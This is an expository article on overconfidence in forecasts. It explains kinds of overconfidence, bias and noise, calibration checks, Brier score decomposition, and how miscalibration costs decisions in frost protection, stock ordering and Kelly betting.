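# Overconfident Forecasts and the Decisions Based on Them

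## Overconfidence, noise and the quality of a decision

In the study of judgment and forecasting, overconfidence is certainty greater than the evidence or the track record justifies. Researchers have offered it as an explanation for wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles. It matters to anyone who acts on a forecast, because the right action depends on both what the forecaster expects and how sure the forecaster ought to be. A firm that expects to sell about 10,000 units will order stock differently if the plausible range of sales is 4,000 to 16,000 than if it is 9,000 to 11,000.

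Forecasters express how sure they are in two main ways. A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance that the regulator approves a drug by June. A range forecast gives a lower and an upper limit for a quantity, and the chance that it will fall between them. A single case rarely shows whether a forecast was good, since it will sometimes rain on days with a 30% chance of rain. Forecasts are well calibrated when, over many cases, the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time and 90% ranges contain the answer about 90% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives every day of the year the same average chance of rain can be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Such a forecaster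 lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

The word "overconfidence" has caused a good deal of confusion, because psychologists have used it for three different errors. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), sorted the empirical studies and found that roughly 64% dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and 5% with overplacement. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, gives an everyday case of each:

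- **Overestimation** is expecting a better result than occurs. Professional golfers typically believe they sink about 75% of their six-foot putts, when the real figure is closer to 55%.
- **Overplacement** is wrongly believing oneself better than other people. In one well-known result, 93% of American drivers rated themselves better than average.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. People asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile typically give one that contains it only about half the time.

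Overestimation and overplacement tend to occur on different tasks. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy and some very hard. On the hard quizzes, people got 0.71 answers right on average and believed they had got 1.50. On the easy ones, they got 8.86 right and believed they had got 8.64, a slight underestimate. Overplacement tends to follow the opposite pattern, with people ranking themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones.

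Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know only roughly how well they did, so they sensibly adjust their estimate towards the score they had expected beforehand. They know even less about how others did, so they adjust their estimate of others' scores further. Someone who has just done very well on an easy quiz will then underrate her own score, underrate everyone else's by more, and conclude that she is ahead, even if she isn't vain.

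Overprecision is more persistent. The way a question is asked affects how much of it appears, but Moore and Healy found that these variations did not turn it into underprecision. They also admitted that their theory offers little guidance on when to expect overprecision.

In much of the older evidence, overrating one's performance can't be separated from being too sure of one's beliefs. In a common design, researchers ask a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then ask how likely the participant is to have answered correctly. Somebody who reports 90% confidence across many such questions and gets 70% right has made both errors, because with only two possible answers they are the same mistake. About 74% of the studies of overestimation used this design. Confusing different kinds of overconfidence also does harm outside the laboratory.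 As Collins points out, evidence that drivers think themselves above average is not evidence that overconfidence led a company into a disastrous merger.

For somebody relying on a forecast, overprecision is usually the form to worry about, and "overconfidence" without further qualification means overprecision from here on.

### Bias, noise and the error equation

Forecasts can err through bias, which is error that leans the same way on average, or through noise, which is scatter with no direction. Noise gets much less attention, which *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony, who teaches business strategy, and the law professor Cass Sunstein, aims to correct. The book opens with a picture of a shooting range, reprinted in the same writers' *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*. One team's shots show bias because they cluster tightly, low and to the left of the bullseye.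 Another team's shots show noise because they land all over the target, centred roughly on the bullseye.

The back of a target shows how scattered the shots are but not where the bullseye is, so it reveals noise but not bias. An organisation can likewise measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving several people the same case. Kahneman did this at an insurance company, where executives expected two randomly chosen underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same case. The average difference was about 50%, as he recalls in Contagious' *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*. People also disagree with themselves. When software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, their two answers differed by 71% on average.

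The error equation puts bias and noise on one scale. The error in any single judgment is the bias (the average error) plus whatever is left over, which Kahneman and his co-authors call noisy error. Square the errors, so that misses in opposite directions can't offset each other, and average them:

**mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

Noise here is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their typical distance from their own average. The mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, with no cross term, because the errors' deviations from their average sum to zero. Suppose five analysts forecast sales of 95, 105, 110, 115 and 125, and actual sales are 100. The average forecast is 110, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. The forecasts differ from their average by 15, 5, 0, 5 and 15, and the mean of those squares, which is the noise squared, is also 100.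 The errors are −5, 5, 10, 15 and 25, with a mean square of 200. Removing either all the bias or all the noise would halve the mean squared error.

Noise matters even when it averages out, as Sibony illustrates with insurance pricing. If a company sets some premiums too high and others too low, both errors cost it money, even if the average premium is correct. Averaging several independent judgments of the same case before acting on any of them reduces noise, but Kahneman stresses that it does not reduce bias.

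Noise has parts of its own. Level noise is the difference between judges' average levels: one judge is severe across the board and another is lenient. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges respond to particular cases, as when one is hardest on drug offences and another on fraud. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgment of the same case at different times, from tiredness, mood or the order in which information arrived. The terms are a little slippery. Pattern noise sometimes includes occasion noise, and *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), a paper applying the book's ideas to cancer radiotherapy, uses it that way:

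**system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²**

William Bernstein, reviewing the book for Advisor Perspectives, complained that it never wrote out the full sum of the components of error. He supplied it himself by adding the squares of bias, level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. Stable pattern noise, the part of pattern noise that persists from one day to the next, is in most cases the largest of these. It is also hard to find by introspection. People can sense that they are tired, or know that they have a reputation for gloom, but a lasting and idiosyncratic way of weighing evidence just feels like seeing the case correctly.

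### What nobody could have known

Even a forecaster free of bias and noise would still make errors, because much of the future can't be predicted from anything knowable today. Kahneman and his co-authors call this objective ignorance. It limits how accurate forecasts can be, often to a low level. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, reports from their book that judges' predictions in personnel selection correlate with later performance at only 0.28 on average. This means that the higher-rated of two candidates turns out to be the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Simple statistical rules, which have no noise, beat human judges consistently but not by much. If noise were the judges' main limitation, one would expect the rules to win by more.

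An organisation should respond differently to noise and to objective ignorance. It can reduce noise by using more forecasters or a more disciplined procedure. It can't reduce objective ignorance when it makes a forecast, so it should acknowledge that ignorance by keeping ranges wide and probabilities away from 0 and 1.

### Why unseen noise makes forecasters too sure

A forecaster who does not see the noise in a judgment will be too sure of it. Suppose an analyst forecasts sales for many products. Even a perfect reading of the evidence would miss actual sales with a standard deviation of 10 units, because of objective ignorance. The analyst's own readings scatter around the perfect one with a standard deviation of another 10, which is noise. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so her forecasts miss with a standard deviation of about 14. If the errors also follow a bell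 curve, an accurate 90% range has to extend about 23 units either side of her estimate. But if she assumes her reading is perfect, she allows only for objective ignorance and extends the range about 16 units. Her 90% ranges then contain actual sales about 76% of the time, so she is overconfident even though her forecasts are unbiased.

The same calculation suggests that noise alone would lower the hit rate to the 50% of the Nile question only if her readings scattered more than twice as widely as the true values do. That can happen on an unfamiliar subject, but results that bad probably have other causes as well.

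One reason the forecaster doesn't notice the noise in her judgment is that noise is a property of a set of judgments, and she has only one. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman told Nesterak that it makes no sense to blame noise for the error in a particular judgment. Making the judgment again doesn't help much, because people who recognise a problem tend to repeat their earlier answer. Her confidence comes from the coherence of the story she has built, a feeling psychologists call the illusion of validity. Kahneman and his co-authors call the general habit of ignoring noise in one's own judgments "noise neglect".

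How much they made of the connection is open to dispute. Bernstein, who considers overconfidence the likeliest cause of most forecasting failures, objected that it "gets only the briefest of mentions". He compared the book to a textbook on infectious disease entitled "Fever", because he regards noise as a symptom and thinks one should look for its cause. This is a bit harsh. Hai-Jew quotes a passage in which the authors describe people who believe in impossibly accurate prediction as not just overconfident but in "denial of ignorance". But that passage concerns the unpredictability of the world, and it does not show how to work out how much less certain a noisy forecaster should be. The book's main tool, the noise audit, does not show this either. An audit collects several people's answers to the same case and measures how much they vary. To find out whether those people are overconfident,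 one must also ask how sure each of them is.

By the 1990s some psychologists were already arguing that random error could produce overconfidence by itself. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of being right on every question, but her reported confidence varies randomly between 50% and 90%, with an average of 70%. Her average confidence is exactly right, but the answers she marks as 90% certain are correct only 70% of the time. Anyone who acts only on her most confident answers will therefore be relying on confidence that is too high. Harvey (1997) objected that psychologists who argued this way were using "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. That is fair as a point about psychology, since random variation in reported confidence isn't a tendency to be too certain. But it makes little difference to someone acting on the 90%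 figure, which is too high either way.

*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* reports experiments in which people faced different penalties for guessing too high and too low. They adjusted their estimates less than their actual knowledge warranted, so their excess certainty showed in what they did as well as in what they reported. Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, attributes this excess certainty to a failure to consider all the ways one could be wrong, presumably including one's own noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built this neglect into a statistical model of forecasters who are unaware of their own noise and bias.

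### How critics received "Noise"

The New York Times Book Review, in the extract on Book Marks' *Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony, and Cass R. Sunstein*, was persuaded by the case *Noise* makes for a large clean-up of professional judgment. Prospect's *Signal failure* mocked one author's claim to have "discovered a new continent", since statisticians had studied the subject long before. The blog post *Gaurav Sood’s review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al* agreed with Sood that the subject deserved a book, and that the book's recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical review of an often weak literature. That charge ought to worry anyone about to adopt the remedies, but it doesn't affect the error equation, which is algebra and doesn't depend on any experiment. Kahneman himself called the book "premature in a way". He had begun it in his eighties and would have liked to spend twenty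 years on it instead of six.

Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, objected to the shooting-range metaphor itself, because it assumes that the world is full of bullseyes and that decision problems have correct answers. A reader writing in Issues in Science and Technology's *Understanding Noise in Human Judgments* had a related worry that Kahneman seemed to think everyone would be better off reaching roughly the same decisions. Kay's objection has limited force for forecasts, because sales figures and election results eventually arrive and anyone can measure the error. Kahneman and his coauthors also concede that their equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, where no true value exists. Kay's objection is stronger for decisions. Whether to launch a product depends on both the forecast and what the firm stands to gain and lose, and there is no correct answer to check the decision against afterwards.

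### Good decisions and good outcomes

Judging a decision by its outcome is unreliable whenever luck plays a part, even if there is no correct answer to compare the decision with. Suppose a launch will earn £3 million if the product succeeds and lose £2 million if it fails, and that the chance of success, on the best reading of the available evidence, is 30%. The expected result, which is each outcome weighted by its probability, is a loss of £0.5 million. An overconfident forecaster puts the chance at 60%, which turns the expected loss into an apparent gain of £1 million, and the firm goes ahead. Three times in ten the product succeeds and the forecaster gets the credit. The decision was still bad because the firm should have expected a loss, and a firm that repeats it often enough will lose money.

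Decision quality is the result one should expect from a choice, given what the chooser could have known at the time. If it depended instead on what the chooser believed, the firm's decision would count as excellent, because by its own forecast it stood to gain £1 million, and overconfidence could never harm a decision. Noise in the forecast lowers decision quality because the same evidence could have been read more consistently, but objective ignorance does not, because it concerns what the chooser could not have known.

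Kahneman and his co-authors recommend evaluating the process of judgment when the outcome can't show whether a judgment was good, as with long-term forecasts. This is sensible, but an orderly process can still produce a forecast that is far too confident, so it is also worth checking past forecasts against their outcomes where these exist. Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong past judgments were but a flawed guide to how rational they were, since a forecaster may have reasoned well from misleading evidence. If her past forecasts were overconfident, someone deciding whether to rely on her next one can still treat her 60% as less than 60%, without settling whether she reasoned badly.

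## Checking whether forecasts are overconfident

Checking for overconfidence means comparing a forecaster's predictions with what happened, over enough cases for luck to average out. It doesn't require knowing why the forecaster is overconfident. In *Stay calibrated* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team proposed calibration as the benchmark for any attempt to improve people's judgment, but acknowledged that good calibration doesn't guarantee a good decision.

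### Collecting and grouping the forecasts

Checking for overconfidence requires a list of forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Each forecast needs a date, a stated probability and wording clear enough to settle whether the event happened. "Sales will probably be strong" is too vague to score. The list should include forecasts that led to no action or that everyone has forgotten, because people tend to remember the spectacular hits and misses. If there are too many to score, a random sample is much safer than a hand-picked one.

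The next step is to group forecasts with the same or similar probabilities and work out how often the events in each group happened. Suppose a forecaster has made 100 forecasts, half at 90% and half at 10%:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 10% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

She can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but she exaggerates the difference. When forecasts are overconfident, the observed frequencies at both ends of the table are closer to the middle than the stated probabilities. If events in both groups had happened less often than she said, the problem would more likely be a bias towards expecting things to happen.

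One real calibration table comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, which 2,860 people made over three years on questions such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. On average, forecasters gave the outcome they thought most likely a probability of 65.4%, and it happened 63.3% of the time, which is very good calibration.

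The most confident forecasts were less reliable than the average suggests. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, so they failed twice as often as they should have. The 7.8% of forecasts that expressed complete certainty came true only 84% of the time. Extreme forecasts did worst when people made them early in the period a question was open. The agency had deliberately left out questions whose answer looked more than 90% or less than 10% likely, so people were expressing certainty about hard questions. Forecasts that express certainty about routine matters may well be more reliable.

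Asking forecasters how much they know is a poor substitute for the table. Moore and colleagues found that self-rated expertise had no strong relation to accuracy or calibration. In the second year, forecasters on average rated their own expertise below the middle of the group, but they were still slightly overconfident.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score summarizes a whole record as the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example, 35 of the 50 events forecast at 90% happened, and each has a squared difference of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The 15 that did not happen each have a squared difference of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average for the group is 0.25. The 10% group is a mirror image, so it also averages 0.25.

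Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25 too. Yet if the forecaster had said 70% and 30% instead, on the same events and with the same knowledge, her score would have been 0.21. To see where the difference comes from, one can split the score into three parts:

**Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty**

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, which is 50% here. Both averages weight each group by the number of forecasts in it. Base uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself, so it depends only on the events.

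| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

A forecaster's overconfidence can exactly cancel the benefit of her knowledge, so that she scores the same as someone with no useful information. Two forecasters with the same score can therefore need quite different treatment.

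Comparing raw scores across different sets of events is also misleading, because base uncertainty varies between them. For events that happen 5% of the time, always forecasting 5% earns a score of about 0.05 without any skill at telling one case from another. The split of the score into components is exact only when every forecast in a group has the same stated probability. Some published scores also add the squared errors for the event and for its opposite, which doubles the result, so comparing published figures requires knowing which version each one uses.

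### How many forecasts are enough

Small samples are the main practical obstacle. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts at 90% confidence will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. If a manager checks ten such forecasters on ten forecasts each, at least one has about a 50% chance of looking this bad through luck alone.

The opposite mistake, missing real overconfidence, is easier to make. A forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time will still get eight or more out of ten right about 38% of the time. But with 50 forecasts at 90%, a calibrated forecaster would get 35 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the example above.

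These calculations assume that the forecasts succeed or fail independently. Twenty forecasts that all depend on whether a recession arrives provide closer to one forecast's worth of evidence than twenty. The Good Judgment data require the same caution, because nearly half a million forecasts covered only 344 questions, about 1,400 for each. One surprising result could count against many forecasters at once.

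### The slope in log-odds

A record often contains many different probabilities with only a few forecasts at each, which makes a table of groups ragged. Analysts can instead fit a line through all the forecasts. They first convert each probability *p* into log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. The scale treats the step from 90% to 99% as a big one, and rightly so, because the forecaster is claiming to be wrong a tenth as often. The line is:

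**log-odds of the event happening = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the stated probability**

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, estimates *a* and *b* from the individual outcomes. Perfectly calibrated forecasts have *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A slope *b* below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. If *a* is not 0, this suggests that the forecasts tend to make events seem either too likely or too unlikely. In the example, the forecast of 90% has log-odds of 2.20 and the observed 70% has log-odds of 0.85, so the slope is 0.85/2.20, or about 0.39. Forecasters can also use the fitted line to correct later forecasts.

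The slope depends partly on how the analyst handles forecasts of 0% and 100%, which have infinite log-odds and have to be replaced with something like 1% and 99%. A single slope can also hide miscalibration confined to one part of the scale, like the false certainties in the Good Judgment data. It is best to look at the table as well.

### Checking ranges

The basic check for range forecasts is to count how often the outcome falls inside the range. If 90% ranges contain the outcome 60% of the time, they are probably too narrow. Company executives often give ranges that are too narrow, and ranges given in laboratory experiments can be far too narrow. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports an experiment in which participants set limits meant to contain 90% of the true values. The limits contained only about 30% to 35% of them.

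Counting the misses on each side of the ranges helps show whether the forecasts are also biased. In that experiment, most of the misses were estimates that were too high, so bias was part of the problem. A range of reasonable width will miss if it is centred in the wrong place. One way to separate bias from overly narrow ranges is to shift every range to correct for the forecaster's average error, then count the hits again. Any remaining shortfall comes from ranges that are too narrow. Any report of the hit rate should also include the average width, because anyone can reach 100% with ranges too wide to be useful.

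When the right amount of uncertainty is known, researchers can compare it directly with the stated amount. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) asks how likely each possible value is. He then compares the average distance from the middle in the stated distribution with the same measure in the true distribution. A smaller spread in the stated distribution indicates overprecision.

Results from one question format don't transfer reliably to another. Li (2024) tested people on baseball forecasts, visual puzzles and guesses of people's weight, and found that different measures of precision correlated less than they would if they all captured the same trait. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, report that people are more overconfident when they give ranges than when they give probabilities. They attribute most of the difference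 to how random error in judgment interacts with the format. Someone who relies on an analyst's sales ranges should therefore check those ranges rather than her score on a probability quiz.

### Inferring certainty from what people do

Asking for a 90% range assumes that people understand what one is. Albert Mannes and Don Moore avoided this assumption in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* by inferring certainty from behaviour. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes their three studies, in which participants estimated the local high temperature on randomly chosen days and earned lottery tickets for accuracy. In some trials, a close estimate earned tickets whether it was too high or too low. In others, only correct guesses and overestimates earned tickets, or only correct guesses and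 underestimates did.

Someone who is certain of the temperature has no reason to change her answer when the payoff changes, but someone who is unsure should move it in the safer direction, and further the less sure she is. To take a simpler payoff than theirs, suppose the penalty for each degree of underestimation is three times the penalty for each degree of overestimation. Her best answer is the one with a 75% chance of being at or above the true temperature. If her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, she should add about 7 degrees to her middle estimate. If she adds only 3.5, she is acting as though her errors were half as large as they are.

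Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but too little, and the more confident they were, the less they adjusted. Feedback on their accuracy corrected this only when the researchers inflated the participants' errors by a factor of 2.5.

Someone might also adjust her forecast too little for the payoff because she dislikes submitting a number she thinks is wrong, or because she misjudges how much to adjust. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* attributes the effect to participants' subjective confidence, which makes these explanations less likely to fully explain the effect. The method can also be used outside the laboratory. For example, a project manager who says that a delivery date is uncertain, but leaves no slack when lateness would be ruinous, is more certain than she claims.

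### Random error and the way results are grouped

The psychologists who blamed random error for overconfidence regarded much of it as an artefact of measurement. Studies that looked at people's probability judgments as a function of the objective probability had found them too cautious, while calibration studies had found them overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data. Grouping the data by stated probability made people look overconfident, and grouping it by objective probability made them look underconfident. Random error in the reported judgments could account for both results. Soll made a similar case in 1996.

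Suppose, for example, that 100 events each have a 90% chance of happening and another 100 each have a 10% chance. A forecaster states the correct probability for 80 events in each set, but through random error she states 10% for the other 20 likely events and 90% for the other 20 unlikely ones.

- **Grouped by stated probability:** of the 100 events she puts at 90%, 80 really have a 90% chance, so about 72 of them happen. The other 20 have a 10% chance, so about 2 of them happen. Her 90% forecasts come true 74% of the time, and she looks overconfident.
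- **Grouped by real probability:** for the 100 events with a 90% chance, she states 90% on 80 occasions and 10% on 20, an average of 74%. She looks underconfident.

She has no general tendency to be too sure or too cautious. Random slips in either direction produce both results.

### The hard–easy effect

Random error also causes much of the hard–easy effect, the finding that people are more overconfident on hard sets of questions than on easy ones. When each question has two possible answers, people are typically overconfident on sets where they get less than about 75% right and underconfident on sets where they get more. An organisation that sorted its forecasters' records by success rate would probably see a similar pattern, and might conclude that its forecasters fail to notice when conditions get difficult.

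Comparing forecasters' accuracy with their overconfidence can be misleading, because overconfidence is usually measured as average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Luck in the share of correct answers therefore affects both. Suppose a perfectly calibrated analyst makes ten forecasts a quarter, each with a 75% chance of being right. In a lucky quarter she gets nine right and looks 15 points underconfident. In an unlucky one she gets six right and looks 15 points overconfident, although her calibration hasn't changed.

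Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proved how general this is. Write *d* for the share correct on a test and *f* for average confidence. Then:

**cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = cov(*d*, *f*) − var(*d*)**

A negative result means that overconfidence falls as the share correct rises, which is the hard–easy effect. The result must be negative whenever the share correct varies more from test to test than average confidence does. It nearly always does, because each answer is either right or wrong, while confidence takes less extreme values. For one typical spread of question difficulty, Merkle calculated that the effect is certain to appear unless the random error in people's stated confidence has a variance of at least 0.167, but published estimates of that variance are between 0.015 and 0.03. Perfect and hopeless judges therefore both show the effect, so it can't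 distinguish them.

The ends of the scale add to the effect. On a confidence scale from 50% to 100%, people can't appear underconfident if they get only half the answers right, or overconfident if they get them all right. Juslin and colleagues tried to correct for both this problem and luck in 17 data sets from their own laboratory. To deal with luck in the share of right answers, they measured difficulty on one half of each set and overconfidence on the other. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for each 10-point rise in accuracy. Afterwards it fell by 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They warned that each correction rests on assumptions and that errors could accumulate. Splitting the record in half is easy, though, and worth doing when comparing good and bad quarters.

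### Whether the questions were fair

Juslin and colleagues also objected to how the questions were chosen. Quiz setters like surprising facts, such as New York being south of Rome despite its cold winters, and a quiz full of them will make people who reason sensibly look overconfident. The review covered 95 groups of participants who answered selected questions and 35 who answered questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all German cities above a certain size. Average confidence was 73% in both cases. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence fell from 9 points to 1.

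Other psychologists replied that the random questions were easier. When Juslin and colleagues compared only hard sets of equal difficulty, overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. The difference supports their complaint about selection. They attributed the 5 points on the random questions largely to the artefacts described above. Three years earlier, Harvey had concluded that some overconfidence remains even when researchers choose questions fairly.

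Question selection could also affect more recent quiz results. Egan (2024) gave 30 true-or-false questions to a representative sample of 2,024 British adults, who were 83% confident on average and 68% correct. A representative sample of people doesn't make the questions representative. But the 15-point gap is about twice what the trend in the older studies would predict for selected questions of that difficulty, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it.

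### Whether the dispute matters to a decision-maker

Grouping forecasts by stated probability is the right analysis for someone deciding whether to act on a stated 90%, because she knows only the stated probability of a future event, not the real one. If an action is worth taking only when success is more than 80% likely, a 90% forecast from the forecaster with the random slips is not enough reason to take it, since such forecasts come true 74% of the time. The same is true for a second forecaster, who makes no slips but always says 90% when the real chance is 74%.

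Random errors in the forecasts will keep affecting the numbers she receives, but an unlucky run of outcomes won't repeat itself in the next batch, so she would be wrong to mark the forecaster down for it. Unfair questions are also a problem for her if the evidence of overconfidence comes from a quiz rather than from forecasts like those she will use.

The cause of the overconfidence also matters when she can ask for a second opinion. Suppose the second forecaster is as prone to slips as the first, but their slips are independent. If both say 90%, the chance of success rises from 74% to about 85%, which is enough to act on. If both forecasters instead habitually exaggerate and work from the same evidence, the second opinion leaves the chance at 74%.

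## Calculating what overconfidence costs a decision

An overconfident forecast does harm only through the actions people take because of it. The harm is the difference between the expected result of the action the forecast leads to and that of the best action, both calculated using the true chances. The forecaster's record provides an estimate of those chances. If events she put at 4% have happened 15% of the time, the calculation should use 15%.

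### Whether to protect

Suppose it costs a grower £10 to protect a tree from frost, and frost kills an unprotected tree worth £100. Without protection the expected loss is £100 times the chance of frost, so protection pays whenever that chance is above 10%. This is the grower's decision threshold. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, derive the threshold for other decisions from two amounts, the gain *G* from acting when the event happens and the loss *L* from acting when it doesn't:

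**threshold = *L* / (*G* + *L*)**

For the grower, *G* is £90 (the tree minus the cost of protecting it) and *L* is £10, which gives 10% again.

Suppose the forecast is 4% and the true chance is 15%. The grower leaves the tree unprotected, with an expected loss of £15. Protection would have cost £10, so the overconfidence costs £5 on average. On another night the forecast is 60% and the true chance is 45%. This forecast is off by 15 points instead of 11, but the error costs nothing because the grower protects the tree, which is the right choice at either probability.

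Aldous and Bruss (2023) give the general rule in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*. If the forecast and the true chance are on the same side of the threshold, the cost is zero. If they are on opposite sides, the cost is the distance from the true chance to the threshold, multiplied by *G* + *L*. A forecast of 9% costs the grower £1 if the true chance is 11%, and £50 if it is 60%.

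Take again the forecaster whose 90% forecasts came true 70% of the time and whose 10% forecasts came true 30% of the time, and suppose she makes equal numbers of each. The table gives the average cost per tree for three growers who pay different amounts for protection:

| Cost of protection | Acting on her forecasts as stated | Acting on 70% and 30% instead | Ignoring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £25 | £20 | £20 (always protect) |
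| £50 | £40 | £40 | £50 (either way) |
| £80 | £55 | £50 | £50 (never protect) |

Her overconfidence costs the middle grower nothing, because it exaggerates the chances without moving any of them across 50%. It costs the other two £5 a tree. Both would do better to ignore her, even though she can tell likely frosts from unlikely ones.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows how to spot this in a record. Acting on forecasts beats never acting if the event happened more often than the threshold among cases with forecasts at or above it. It beats always acting if the event happened less often than the threshold among cases with forecasts below it. The first grower's forecasts fail the second check, since frost came on 30% of the nights with forecasts below a 20% threshold. A model that Hoessly fitted to data on seriously ill hospital patients, using only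 their age and blood pressure, also failed it at thresholds between roughly 10% and 23%, where treating everyone would have been better than following the model. Forecasts can fail either check by chance when the record is small.

Errors do the most harm when the true chance could easily be on either side of the threshold, and *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports the same sensitivity for medical risk scores. Aldous and Bruss show that the average harm over many different decisions grows roughly with the square of the forecasting error, because an error twice as large is about twice as likely to cross a threshold and about twice as harmful when it does. They exclude unlikely events with large consequences, so the rule is a poor guide to disasters.

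### How much to stock

Many decisions are about how much to do, such as how much stock to order. Suppose demand for a product follows a bell curve with an average of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 300. Each missed sale costs £9 and each unsold unit costs £1. The standard rule, set out in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012), is to choose the stock level that demand will stay within with this probability:

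**cost of a missed sale / (cost of a missed sale + cost of an unsold unit)**

Here that is 9/10. The 90% point of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so the right order is about 1,384 units. The expected cost of missed sales and leftovers is then about £526.

A planner who gets the average right but believes the standard deviation is 150 will order about 1,192 units. Stock then runs out 26% of the time instead of 10%, and the expected cost rises to about £666. She has no warning, because her own forecast puts the cost at only about £263. Most of the gap between £263 and £666 comes from uncertainty that no order could remove. Her overconfidence costs her the avoidable part, about £139.

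If she were half as overconfident and believed the standard deviation was 225, the extra cost would be about £31, less than a quarter as much. A little overprecision adds little cost in a decision like this one. It adds none if a missed sale and an unsold unit cost the same, because the best order is then 1,000 whatever the standard deviation, so even a planner who thinks demand is almost certain will order the right amount. When the costs are unequal, overprecision pulls the order towards average demand, which is also where people in stocking experiments tend to order.

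Planners sometimes protect against misjudging the shape of the demand curve by ordering for the worst curve with the same average and variance as their forecast, a method due to Herbert Scarf. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) points out that this doesn't help if the average and variance are themselves wrong. In the example, Scarf's rule gives 1,400 units for a standard deviation of 300 and 1,200 for a standard deviation of 150. The precaution would add eight units to the overconfident planner's order.

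### How much to stake

Overconfidence is most dangerous when each result determines how much there is to risk next time. Suppose a bettor can repeatedly stake part of her wealth at even odds on an event with a true chance of 60%. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets and investments, picks the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, by maximizing the average logarithm of wealth. With a chance *p* of winning and a fraction *f* of wealth at stake, that average grows each round by:

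***p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)**

At even odds the best fraction is 2*p* − 1, which is 20% of wealth here. The next table shows what happens if she applies the rule to a mistaken belief:

| Believed chance | Stake | Actual long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 0% |
| 55% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 65% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 40% | −0.2% |
| 80% | 60% | −8.1% |

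After 100 rounds with 60 wins, a bettor who staked 20% of her wealth each time has about 7.5 times what she started with. One who staked 40% has lost about 22%, even though every bet was in her favour. Aldous and Bruss explain this pattern with an approximation. When the true chance of winning is a little above 50%, growth is about 2(δ² − ξ²), where δ is the true edge over 50% and ξ is the error in judging it. An error as large as the edge therefore reduces growth to about zero. Too much caution can't do worse than that, because the bettor stops betting, but the losses from overconfidence have no such limit.

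This conclusion assumes that the bettor wants long-run growth. The 40% stake earns more when averaged over all possible sequences of wins and losses, 8% a round against 4%, because a few extremely lucky sequences pull up the average. Someone betting once with money she can spare might reasonably prefer the larger stake.

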